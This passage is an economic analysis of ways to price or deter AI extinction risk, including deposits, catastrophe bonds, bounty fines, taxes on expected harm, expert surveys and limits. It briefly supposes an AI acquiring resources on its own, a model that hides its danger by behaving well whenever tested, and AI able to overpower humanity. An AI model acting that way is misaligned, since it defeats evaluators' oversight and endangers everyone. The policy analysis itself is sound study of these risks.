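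Boyd gives the example of a closed landfill. The owner knows that it will have to cap, replant and monitor the site, so a bond usually guarantees that work. Nobody knows whether the landfill will contaminate the groundwater, so the owner usually insures against that. Extinction is also uncertain, which is one reason to doubt that a bond suits it.

Instead of using a surety, a firm can deposit cash with an independent custodian, in an escrow account or a trust fund. The firm gets back whatever remains once it has met its obligations.

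### What mining bonds achieved

Regulators held about $10.2 billion of guarantees for coal mines in 2017, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About three-quarters of this was in surety bonds. Operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016, EHS Daily Advisor reported. According to Courthouse News, the money covered the cost of restoring the land in about 52% of cases. It fell short in about 22%, so regulators often set the guarantees too low. States didn't yet know the outcome of the remaining cases.

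Some guarantees were also weaker than they looked. Many states let a coal company guarantee its reclamation work with only its own finances, and three of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. GAO's *The Availability of Reclamation Bonds for Surface Coal Mining* (1989) describes how six sureties became insolvent between 1985 and 1987, which forced mine operators to replace about 1,300 bonds. Some sureties demanded collateral worth as much as the bond, according to GAO's *Surface Mining* (1988), and a bond on those terms ties up as much of the company's wealth as an escrow account.

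The best evidence that guarantees change behaviour comes from Texas oil and gas. A 2001 law made drillers buy insurance for damage they couldn't pay for from their own assets (American Economic Association). Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then did much less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

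In mining, the state can also check whether the company has met its duty. A coal company must show that plants have grown successfully on the site for five years, or ten in dry areas. West Virginia requires at least 500 woody plants per acre on land that will become forest, and an inspector can count them.

### A bond for dangers without a record

Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, proposed a bond for activities that nobody has tried before. He was worried about surprises like thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause birth defects. The regulator would set the bond at the expected harm from the familiar parts of the activity plus the worst believable loss from the new parts. It would not multiply that worst loss by a probability, because nobody would know what the probability was. It would revise the bond as research came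 in, and eventually keep it or return it.

While the regulator holds a bond of size W, the firm loses interest of rW a year, where r is the interest rate. At 4%, research that persuaded the regulator to reduce the bond by $1 billion would save the firm $40 million a year, so the firm has a reason to pay for it. The bond can also delay a launch. A firm that expects a profit of P from a one-year project will go ahead only if

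rW ≤ P, which means W ≤ P/r

The one-in-a-million project earns $10 billion, so at 4% interest the firm would accept a bond of up to $250 billion for a year. If the regulator asked for a larger bond, the firm would do more research or abandon the project. The regulator would use the interest on the bond to fund its own research. This is useful because, as Perrings concedes, firms' research would tend to understate the danger.

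Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, developed the idea of assurance bonds as an alternative to rules that they thought led to lawsuits and discouraged innovation. Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, assessed the idea using economic research on employers who make workers post bonds against shirking. They identified moral hazard, shortage of cash and legal restrictions as obstacles. Moral hazard can affect both sides, since an employer who keeps the bond of any worker caught shirking has a reason to make false accusations.

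There is far too little cash to cover extinction. The worst believable loss, counting only people alive today, is $80 quadrillion, and interest on that sum would be $3.2 quadrillion a year. The regulator would have to accept a much smaller sum.

### A bond forfeited on extinction

Suppose the regulator requires a bond of $1 trillion, the whole value of the firm in the example, and will keep the money if the firm's AI kills everyone. Like any payment due after extinction, losing the bond wouldn't matter to the firm's owners, so it gives them no extra reason to be careful. A surety that didn't have to set money aside would guarantee the bond for the cost of the paperwork, and an insurer would sell cover against extinction on the same terms.

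Depositing $1 trillion in escrow costs the firm $40 billion a year if the money would earn 4 percentage points more in the business, and this cost is the same however dangerous the firm's work is.

| Chance of extinction | Expected harm | Yearly cost of the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $40 billion |

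The deposit would stop the one-in-a-million project, which earns only $10 billion, and it would also stop a harmless project with the same earnings. A project that earned $50 billion could go ahead even with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. A firm would not save any money by making its project half as dangerous.

Perrings's version is better because the regulator would ask for a smaller deposit from a safer firm. To make the firm bear $80 billion of expected harm in one year, the regulator would require a $2 trillion deposit, which it would reduce to $1 trillion if the firm halved the risk. The incentive would come entirely from the interest the firm loses while everyone is alive. But the regulator would have to estimate the probability of extinction, and if it could do that, it could charge the firm the $80 billion directly.

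### When would the firm get its money back?

A mining company that posts a reclamation bond gets its money back once trees have regrown on the site. There is no similar test for when to return an AI developer's bond, because a system that has not yet caused a disaster may still cause one. By the rule of three, even 100 years without a disaster would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk of up to about 3%.

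If the regulator returned the $1 trillion after ten years, the deposit would have cost the firm $400 billion, and no deposit would cover the remaining risk. If the regulator never returned it, the bond would amount to a $1 trillion fee. Whatever return date the regulator set, the firm would get the deposit back as long as anyone was alive to return it.

The regulator could return the money once the developer had shut the system down and deleted every copy. This might work for a model that had never left the developer's computers, but if anyone could download the model, nobody could prove that every copy had been deleted.

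### Losing the deposit for breaking a rule

Tan, whose model of the AI race produced the "suicide region", proposes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a developer place money with an independent custodian before it deploys. The developer would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong.

The cost of ruin cancelled out of Tan's race because both players bore it. Only the player that deploys can lose the deposit, so the deposit doesn't cancel. If its size is D_private, Tan calculates that each player wants to go first when the prize exceeds

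[I + (1 − π)D_private] / [π(1 − 2S)]

where I is the investment, π is the chance that the system is safe and S is the follower's share of the prize. In the earlier example (I = 100, π = one half, S = 0, and ruin costing each player 1,000), a deposit of 2,000 raises the threshold from 200 to 2,200, the point at which a planner who cared about both players would deploy.

In general, Tan finds that the deposit should be twice the cost of ruin to one player. He admits that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

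However, the formula doesn't match the proposal. It multiplies the deposit by 1 − π, so the developer loses the money only if the system is unsafe. If an unsafe system kills everyone, the developer isn't alive to bear the loss, so the threshold stays at 200 however large the deposit is. If half of the unsafe outcomes leave survivors, a deposit of 2,000 raises the threshold only to 1,200.

The rule Tan describes in words works better. A developer that deploys without a certificate loses its deposit even if the system turns out to be safe, and in that case it is alive to regret the loss. Suppose that any disaster would come too soon for the owners to spend the money first. The deposit then matters with probability π, and the threshold becomes

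[I + πD_private] / [π(1 − 2S)]

With a one-half chance of safety, a deposit of 2,000 again gives 2,200, even if every failure is fatal. A penalty for dangerous conduct can therefore discourage a developer from risking extinction, because the developer loses money in the futures where people survive. The penalty is less effective against a developer that expects disaster. If the chance of safety were one in ten, the deposit would have to be 18,000 to match the planner's threshold.

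Tan gives a different reason for thinking that the deposit would deter extinction. He argues that developers can't ignore fatal failures because they can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. But a developer that is unsure will still count the loss of its deposit only in the outcomes it would survive.

Tan also acknowledges that a developer might accept losing its deposit in order to win. With a prize of 600, a deposit above 400 removes the incentive to go first, but with a prize of 6,000 the deposit has to exceed 5,800. If the prize is dominance over everyone else, perhaps no deposit would be large enough. The scheme also needs a certifier who can recognise a dangerous system and a custodian whom the players can't overrule, which is hard to arrange when the players are the United States and China.

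### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Tan suggests a catastrophe bond as another way to hold the developer's money. But in an ordinary catastrophe bond, investors put up the money and bear the loss. Insurers use these bonds to pass on hurricane and earthquake risks that are too expensive for them to bear alone.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a predefined disaster happens, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends.

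The article considers three kinds of trigger. A court award would be accurate, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI acquiring more than a set amount of resources on its own, would release the money sooner, but the right events are hard to choose. Using the total losses caused by AI across the industry would avoid disputes about whose system was responsible, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones. A combination might move the money into escrow after a technical failure and pay it out once a court had confirmed liability.

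Reti and Weil guess that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a coupon of 10% to 14%, because they dislike risks that nobody can measure. Five leading developers each paying $10 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The upper figure is 1/20,000 of the loss from a million deaths. Reti and Weil suggest that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion.

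An independent index would rate each developer's safety, and riskier developers would pay higher coupons. By the article's formula, a developer that halved its expected losses would halve its coupon, saving $5 million a year. That saving is five to seven times the reduction in expected payouts, so investors' dislike of uncertainty increases the reward for safety. But $5 million is small compared with the hundreds of millions that, according to AI Frontiers, leading developers already spend each year on safety research and compliance. The reward would be larger if a law required much more cover and investors were willing to supply it.

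### Why the yield leaves out extinction

An investor can buy the catastrophe bond or a safe government bond that pays interest r. Let δ be the chance of extinction this year, q the chance of a payout if people survive, and c the catastrophe bond's total yield. Suppose a payout takes all of the investor's money. If she cares only about her average return, the two bonds are equally attractive when

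(1 − δ)(1 − q)(1 + c) = (1 − δ)(1 + r)

Both bonds are worthless to her after extinction, so 1 − δ appears on both sides and cancels:

c = (1 + r)/(1 − q) − 1

With interest at 4% and a 2% chance of a payout, a catastrophe bond yields 6.1%, whether the chance of extinction is zero or one in ten. Real investors would want more than 6.1% because they dislike risk, but the extra yield would cover only losses they would survive.

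Weil told Filan that extinction is "practically non-compensable", yet according to the article, the bonds should make it less likely. The safety index could help, because its assessors could mark a developer down for behaviour that might lead to extinction, even if investors didn't care about that risk. A lower score would raise the coupon, but investors would then receive more than they needed for their own risk. They would bid up the bond's price, and if the extra money went to the developer, the developer would recover the extra coupon. The bond would then encourage precautions against extinction only where they also prevented disasters that cost investors money.

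The article also says that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this might reveal that AI is more dangerous than developers think. Strong demand wouldn't show that AI is safe, though, because investors might expect either no disaster or one that nobody survives.

A variant called the AI risk bond lets each developer define the bad outcome that would cost investors their money. Auditors would rate how beneficial the system's effects are likely to be and how much they might vary. In the model behind the proposal, investors lose everything if the effects are worse than a set threshold. With a degree of risk aversion a, they are willing to hold the bond when

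(1 − q)(1 − e^(−a(1 + c))) = 1 − e^(−a(1 + r))

where q is the chance of crossing the threshold. If a is 1 and the other numbers are as before, the yield rises from 6.1% to 7.8%. Making the system safer or more predictable reduces q and therefore the yield.

This model treats extinction as one more way to lose the investment, and assumes the safe asset would still pay out afterwards. If we correct this by multiplying both sides by 1 − δ, the extinction risk cancels out again. The mistake matters little for the proposal's own purpose, which is to cover failures of today's systems, such as chatbots that persistently give false information.

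Letting developers write the trigger is a bigger problem. Supporters expect investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is vague or too narrow. Investors may well dislike vagueness, but a narrow trigger suits them because it makes them less likely to lose their money. In the model, too, a threshold that is harder to cross lowers the yield. Developers and investors would both gain from a bond that almost never paid out, at the victims' expense.

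### Paying people to report dangerous work

A fine for dangerous conduct, like Tan's forfeited deposit, falls due while people are alive to pay it. Robin Hanson, who devised the damages formula with eight warning signs, has also proposed a way to enforce such fines. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, he suggested that bounty hunters bring the cases for crime in general and that everyone carry insurance to pay the fines. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, he set the fine at the social harm of one more offence divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement.

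The website Extinction Bounties applies this to activities such as training a new frontier AI model or trying to create a dangerous virus. Anyone in the world whose evidence led to a conviction would collect the fine from the offender. Engineers would buy insurance against false accusations, and insurers would charge more to customers who behaved suspiciously. An online essay, *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent*, suggests that past purchases of the chips used to train AI might raise someone's premium.

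Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* calculates a harm of $82 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, even before dividing by the chance of getting caught. It concludes that fines this large aren't credible and that much smaller ones would be enough, since people who can build advanced AI have plenty of other good job options. It discusses a $1 million fine that bounty hunters could claim again if the work continued, perhaps every day for each person.

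One such fine on each of the 10,000 insiders in the one-in-a-million project would take away their whole gain. If bounty hunters could convict only half of them, each person convicted would have to pay two fines. But the fine would be the same for a careful developer as for a reckless one, so it would work as a ban and give nobody a reason to make a permitted project safer.

The proposal's most serious practical weakness is blackmail. In an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a laboratory faces a $50 million fine, of which the bounty hunter would receive $10 million. The laboratory offers the hunter $15 million for silence, which leaves both better off. The laboratory has still paid something, but the dangerous work continues in secret. Giving the bounty hunter the entire fine would leave little room for such a deal, because the laboratory would have to offer about as much as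 the fine itself.

False accusations are less worrying, since accusers would earn nothing without a conviction, though an innocent laboratory might still face the cost of a trial. Vague rules could also deter researchers who need to experiment on powerful models to make them safer. Extinction Bounties suggests prison for offenders who can't pay.

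## Charging for the risk in advance

A regulator that could estimate the risk of extinction could charge the developer for the expected harm before the work began, and would not need a deposit or a bounty hunter. For the one-in-a-million project, the charge would be $80 billion. Economists disagree about how well such a charge would work even if the amount were right, and the proposals for finding the right amount all have serious gaps.

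### Taxing the harm or the risk of it

A government can tax a firm for the full damage it causes after the damage occurs, or tax it beforehand for the expected damage, whether or not any occurs. A firm would behave the same way under either tax if it cared only about average outcomes, agreed with the government about the odds and could pay any bill.

A tax on realised harm would have the same limits as liability. The $1 trillion firm in the example could pay only a tenth of it after a million deaths and none of it after extinction. The tax on the survivable project's expected harm would be $1 billion, which the firm could pay in full. For extinction, only a tax on expected harm can raise any money.

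The firm would abandon the project rather than pay the $80 billion tax, because the project earns only $10 billion. But suppose the firm could cut the risk to one in 20 million by spending $3 billion on safeguards. The tax would fall to $4 billion, and the firm would go ahead and have $3 billion left. That is the right outcome, just as it was when the factory owner bought a filter. But officials have no instrument that can detect a twentyfold fall in the risk of extinction, as they do for measuring the smoke from a chimney.

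### Developers who expect less harm than the regulator does

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that both taxes go wrong when a developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release an AI system to everybody or test it on a limited group of users. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the system is. In the second period, everyone sees the test results, and the developer either releases the system to everybody or withdraws it. Some of the harm falls on people who don't use the system, and the developer has little reason to care about them. The regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is.

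Suppose, for illustration, that a full release is worth $10 billion to users in each period, and the developer can charge them all of it. If the system is harmful, a full release also does $100 billion of damage to the public in each period, and a partial release does proportionately less. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, while the developer puts it at 5%. By the regulator's estimate, an untested full release would do $20 billion of expected harm per period for a $10 billion benefit.

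A tax on realised harm doesn't prevent that release. The developer multiplies $100 billion by its own 5% estimate of the risk, expects to pay $5 billion and goes ahead at once, even if it is rich enough to pay the full $100 billion. A tax on expected harm does better because the bill is based on the regulator's probability. A developer won't pay $20 billion to earn $10 billion, however safe it thinks its system is.

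But the tax on expected harm still gets the size of the test wrong. Testing on a fraction f of the population costs the developer 10f, in billions of dollars, since the tax is 20f and the sales bring in 10f. Suppose the test gives a clear answer with probability √f. If the answer is that the system is harmless, the second-period tax drops to zero and a full release earns $10 billion. The regulator thinks good news is 80% likely, so it values a clear answer at $8 billion and wants the f that maximises

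8√f − 10f

which is 16% of the population. The developer is 95% sure of good news. It values a clear answer at $9.5 billion and tests on about 23%, which exposes too many people.

The regulator could fix this with a surcharge equal to the extra value the developer sees in the test. For a test on 16% of the population, that comes to $0.6 billion. But the surcharge depends on the developer's private opinion. If the regulator asks, the developer will claim to be as worried as the regulator, and the surcharge will be zero. A single tax rate would be right only on average, so the most optimistic developers would run tests that were too large and the least optimistic would run tests that were too small.

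Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether the system is safe enough to release immediately. If it isn't, the regulator limits the test to the best size (16% here) and later approves the system or orders its withdrawal, depending on the results. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because a developer that bears almost none of the harm will always want to sell to as many people as the limit allows. In the model, this rule reaches the best possible outcome. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely.

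The rule also works when developers can't pay more than they earn from sales, whereas neither tax fully works under that limit. Under a tax on realised harm, the developer ignores any damage beyond the limit. A tax on expected harm still leads to the right decision about the final release, because a tax that takes all the revenue stops the sale anyway. But it fails at the testing stage, because a developer that will lose all its revenue whatever it does has no reason to keep the test small.

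For extinction, however, most of this case against the tax disappears, because nobody can withdraw a system after it has killed everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator should permit a release only if its benefit exceeds the expected harm. A tax on expected harm leads to the same decision, because there is no longer a test whose size the developer could get wrong. The only disagreement that still matters is about the harm to the developer's own people, which for the 10,000 insiders in the one-in-a-million project is $100,000 out of $80 billion.

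### When everyone shares the same estimate

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that a tax charged in advance reaches the best outcome. In his model, two technologies compete, and either may prove harmful. Scientists choose which one to improve, and each industry adopts the one that suits it better. Everyone starts with the same estimate of the danger, and as people use the technology, everyone revises that estimate in the same way.

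Suppose the first technology has a 30% chance of doing $10 billion of harm, so the tax is $3 billion. If half of the economy uses it for a period and no harm appears, Gans's formula lowers the probability to

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.18

and the tax falls to $1.8 billion. With the tax set this way, industries adopt the right technology and scientists work on the right one. (The second result also needs a technical assumption about how quickly extra scientists produce results.)

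The two papers differ mainly because Gans assumes that firms and the government share beliefs about the risk. If the developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model shared the regulator's estimate, the surcharge would be zero and an ordinary tax on expected harm would achieve the best outcome there too. Gans also assumes that using a new technology in the first period is worth the risk, so nobody has to decide how large a test should be. In the second period, his tax would still work despite some disagreement, because the government sets the amount beforehand and a firm pays the same whatever it thinks of the danger.

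When Gans adds some practical limits, liability now does better than the tax, the tax does better than a ban on using the technology, and a ban on research does worst. Gans thinks taxing a mere suspicion of harm might be politically difficult, so in this comparison the government can tax a technology only after somebody has shown that it is harmful. Liability has the advantage because firms that face it also take account of harm that is only possible. Neither liability nor this tax would work for extinction, since nobody could collect the damages and a tax that waited for proof would never begin. Gans thinks bans look better when the harm would exceed the value of even the most advanced version of the technology.

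A firm cannot make its technology safer in either model. Gans's scientists only make technologies more productive, and the developer in the other model chooses only a price and a number of users. Both papers therefore leave out the best reason for preferring a tax to a permit, which is that a taxed firm keeps looking for further safeguards as long as they lower its bill, while a firm that already has its permit gains nothing from them.

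### How much the tax depends on the estimate

The table shows the tax on the one-in-a-million project's firm if the regulator's estimate of the risk were different.

| Estimated chance of extinction | Tax | Does the project go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $0.8 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10 million | $8 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | No |
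| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | No |

The tax rises ten-thousandfold from top to bottom. College graduates' estimates of AI risk vary far more, with a nearly millionfold spread.

For the decision on whether to go ahead, the regulator only has to know whether the risk is above or below one in 8 million, but it needs a more precise estimate to encourage safeguards. A firm facing a tax of $8 trillion would have to convince the regulator that its project was 800 times safer before it could make any profit, so it would probably give up.

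Underestimating the risk also costs much more than overestimating it. If the true risk is one in 100 million and the regulator charges for one in a million, the world loses a project with a net benefit of $9.2 billion. If the true risk is one in 10,000 and the regulator charges for one in 100 million, the project goes ahead with an expected harm of $8 trillion.

When advisers disagree about the risk, the regulator should base the tax on the ordinary average of their probabilities, weighted by credibility, because expected harm depends on that average. Suppose two equally credible advisers put the risk at one in 100 million and one in 10,000. The average is about one in 20,000, so the tax should be $4 trillion. Using one in a million, which is halfway between the two estimates if we count zeros, would give a tax of only $80 billion. Even if the regulator thought the higher estimate had only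 a 1% chance of being right, the tax would be about $81 billion. The highest estimate the regulator takes seriously can therefore determine almost the whole tax. Developers could fairly complain about this, and they would have a strong reason to attack the credibility of anyone who gave a high estimate.

### Paying experts to be honest

Trout, who prefers a fee in advance to Weil's punitive damages, would set the fee by surveying experts. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to pay the fee for each training run. A government agency would work out how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and the experts would estimate the probabilities, perhaps once a year. The experts would include the developers, because they know things about their systems that outsiders don't. In return, the government would cover the cost of disasters that left survivors, but for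 extinction the fee would just be a tax on expected harm.

Ordinarily, we could reward forecasters for being right. Nobody can do that for extinction, so Trout turns to a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the behavioural scientist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how other people will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

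score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

Experts can also earn points for accurate predictions. (The average here is a geometric one.)

Suppose the government asks a group of experts whether a planned model is dangerous, and each has looked at different evidence. If the model is dangerous, 60% of them will have noticed a warning sign, and if it is safe, 20% will mistakenly think they have. Before looking, they all thought the model was equally likely to be dangerous or safe.

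An expert who has noticed a warning sign puts the chance of danger at 75% and expects half of the experts to answer yes. An expert who has noticed nothing puts it at one in three and expects a third of them to answer yes. If the model is dangerous, 60% say yes, but the average prediction was only about 42.5%. Each yes answer then scores ln(0.60/0.425), about 0.34, and each no scores −0.34. If the model is safe, each yes scores −0.59 and each no scores 0.24.

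The experts don't know which case they are in when they answer, but they can work out what to expect:

| | Average score for the honest answer | Average score for the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who noticed a warning sign | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Expert who noticed nothing | 0.05 | −0.28 |

Both kinds of expert do better by telling the truth, as long as they expect most of the others to do the same. Someone who holds an opinion has reason to think it is more common than others realise, because her own evidence is a clue to what they have seen.

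But an honest answer can be wrong, and the scoring never compares answers with what happens. Suppose the model is dangerous but behaves well whenever anyone tests it. Only 20% of the experts then notice a warning sign, the same share as if it were safe. "No" scores 0.24 again, the few who were right lose points, and the government sets a low fee. A larger survey would reduce the effect of mistakes that experts make independently, but not of a mistake they share. An expert who has found a danger that she knows everyone else missed may even score higher by not reporting it, since few others will give her answer.

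The proof that experts do best by answering honestly also assumes that they start from the same view and differ only in the evidence they have seen. This is doubtful for AI risk, since the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment changed their views little after hearing each other's arguments. Trout says that the available studies of the method agree with the theory, but that the method needs more tests.

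### Developers in the survey, and where the fees go

Developers also have a reason to lie that other experts don't. With an $80 billion fee at stake, an answer that lowered it by 1% would save a developer $800 million, so the reward for honesty would have to be larger than that. Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The developer would then have no reason to understate the danger, but it would have a reason to exaggerate it, because its answers would affect only its rivals' fees. The problem would be smaller if independent experts greatly outnumbered the developers, as Trout recommends.

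Trout would reward whistleblowers and heavily fine developers for coordinating their answers. He would also stop participants from polling the experts just before the official survey. Anyone who had seen such a poll could predict the answers accurately, so no answer would be surprisingly common.

The fee may share a flaw Trout found in the old nuclear indemnity charge, which was lower for smaller plants but not for safer ones. He recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. In his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the survey also covered precautions, a careful developer and a reckless one would pay the same for models of the same size. Developers could lower the fee together by funding research that convinced the experts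 that all such models were safer.

Trout wants to use the revenue to help them do that. Safety research benefits every developer, so each would rather let the others pay for it. Under a formula called quadratic financing, developers would contribute to the projects they liked, and the government would top up each project to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. If five developers give $1 million each, the project receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million by itself, the government adds nothing, because only one company thought the research was worth paying for. A developer could cheat by splitting its $5 million among five companies that it secretly controlled, which would also bring in $20 million.

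A generous refund could undo the effect of the fee. If each developer got back 90% of what it had paid, the net fee for the one-in-a-million project would be $8 billion instead of $80 billion, and the project would go ahead. The money therefore has to be used in a way that doesn't depend on how much each developer paid.

### Paying the people at risk

Another possibility is to give the money to the people in danger. Under an idea called apocalypse insurance, a developer would immediately pay everyone for permission to risk their lives. The name is misleading because nobody pays anything after the disaster. For the one-in-a-million project, the $80 billion would come to $10 for each person on Earth, and if the risk were one in 10,000, each person would get $1,000.

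In an ordinary sale, though, either side can refuse. If one person in a million would refuse any sum, there would be 8,000 people who could each stop the project. Some might object on principle to strangers risking their lives for profit. Others might be too rich for any realistic payment to tempt them. For a large risk, refusal would be normal, since in Weitzman's calculation no amount of money makes up for even a 1% chance of death.

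Other people would refuse as a bargaining tactic. Someone who would accept $10 could hold out for $1 million, knowing the developer needed everyone's agreement. Even if nobody held out, negotiating with 8 billion people would cost far more than this project could earn.

If unanimous consent is impossible, the government has to decide how much compensation is enough. We already accept some risks without everyone's consent. Aircraft occasionally crash into houses, but airlines don't need permission from every household on the route. A government could set the payment at $10 per person and let the project go ahead whether or not everyone agreed. This would be a tax with the revenue shared equally among everybody, and a person who would have asked for $1,000 would face the risk against her will.

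Raising the payment would leave fewer people unwilling to accept the risk. If 99% of people would accept it for $200, paying everyone in the world that amount would cost $1.6 trillion, and the other 1%, or 80 million people, would still be unwilling.

A developer that couldn't afford the payments might offer shares of its future profits instead, which seems fair because the people who bore the risk would also enjoy the gains. But the shares would cost the developer nothing today and would pay out only if the AI worked and people survived. A company that expected to take over much of the world economy could promise everyone a fortune and still have no reason to delay the project. Future generations couldn't take part in the sale.

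### Adding the risk to the cost of research

Researchers who study dangerous viruses have faced a similar problem. In 2012, several groups produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and spotting new outbreaks. Opponents feared that an accident or a malicious person could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The US government temporarily stopped funding such experiments and commissioned the firm Gryphon Scientific to study their risks and benefits. The study quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

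Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, propose that funders add a project's expected harm to its cost. If an experiment costs $2 million and does $8 million of expected harm, funders would treat it as a $10 million project and compare it with safe projects that cost $10 million. They already choose between projects with vague benefits, and could keep doing so without putting a price on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

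The price could come from compulsory liability insurance or from a charge set by a central body. Insurance works only if victims can win damages, which isn't always possible. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains. No particular party could be shown to be negligent, so nobody could recover damages, and farmers, taxpayers and shoppers bore the cost. A central charge doesn't depend on identifying who was responsible afterwards, and it could also cover the danger that somebody else misuses the results.

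*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), an earlier version of the proposal, would set the charge by converting expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. Laboratories would pay the agencies that would have to deal with an outbreak, although the danger is global and other countries might reasonably ask for a share. The government would increase research budgets to match the charge, so scientists as a whole would be no poorer, but each would have a reason to choose a safer experiment.

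Cotton-Barratt and colleagues worry that officials' estimates could become political. An insurer that sets its price too low loses money when an accident happens, while an official who makes the same mistake may lose nothing. Laboratories might also hide their accidents if reporting them raised the charge. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the central body could ignore recent accidents when setting the price. That would protect honest reporting, but it would also discard some of the best evidence of how dangerous the work is.

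Even with laboratory records, estimates of the risk vary widely. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon's figures imply that American research of this kind has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally starting a global pandemic. Gryphon also estimated that an influenza outbreak from a laboratory could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the charge for all such research in the United States would be between $0.8 billion and $800 billion a year. The same article assumes that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, so an American charge near the top of that range might mainly lead laboratories to do the work abroad.

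## Delay, testing and permission instead of a price

Instead of charging for a risk, a government can limit how far a technology goes, make developers wait, or refuse permission until the technology passes tests. Under the two-stage rule of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, for example, the government limits a system's first release and then approves or withdraws it. Somebody still has to estimate the danger, but a bad estimate does much less harm under some of these tools than under a tax.

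### When a limit is safer than a tax

Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, compared taxes with limits in a 1974 paper, *Prices vs. Quantities*. A tax sets what firms pay for each unit of pollution and lets them choose the amount, while a limit sets the amount, whatever it costs them. Officials who knew exactly what firms gained from polluting could get the same result either way, so Weitzman worked out which tool does better when officials don't know this.

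Suppose some factories discharge waste into a lake that can absorb 100 tonnes a year, and each tonne beyond that does $1 million of damage. Officials think the 100th tonne saves the factories $100,000 in disposal costs, and that each further tonne saves $1,000 less than the one before. They therefore expect a tax of $100,000 a tonne to hold discharges at 100 tonnes a year.

If each tonne saves the factories $20,000 more than officials think, the factories will discharge 120 tonnes. The extra 20 tonnes save them $2.2 million but do $20 million of damage. If each tonne saves $20,000 less than officials think, the factories will discharge only 80 tonnes, giving up $1.8 million of savings without helping the lake. A limit of 100 tonnes avoids both mistakes.

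The tax does better if there is no threshold and every tonne does $100,000 of damage. Discharging the extra 20 tonnes then saves $2.2 million and does $2 million of damage, while discharging 20 fewer tonnes costs $1.8 million and prevents $2 million of damage. In both cases, the tax beats the limit by $200,000.

When the savings and the damage both change at a steady rate, the advantage of the tax over the limit is

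σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the officials' error about the savings, c is how fast the savings fall with each extra tonne, and b is how fast the damage from each extra tonne rises. A limit is better when b is larger than c. Errors about the damage drop out if they are unrelated to errors about the savings, because officials would aim both tools at the same wrong target.

Extinction risk from AI may well have a threshold. A model below it can't overpower humanity however much people use it, while one just above it might. This favours a limit on capability or computing power over a flat tax on either. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross the next threshold. But nobody knows where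 the dangerous threshold is, and a limit set above it gives no protection.

Weitzman's argument is weaker against a tax on expected harm, because the bill rises as steeply as the estimated risk. But the regulator would need to estimate the risk of every project, while a single limit can apply to all of them.

### Rules beforehand or damages afterwards

Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability with safety rules weighs four considerations, two of which usually favour liability for ordinary accidents. A firm knows its own machines better than a regulator does, and courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit every firm.

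Liability has two decisive weaknesses as a way to control extinction risk. No injurer could pay the damages, and none would be sued. AI developers know more than regulators do, but liability makes use of that knowledge only if developers expect to pay. Safety rules are therefore clearly better for this risk, provided the regulator finds another way to learn what developers know.

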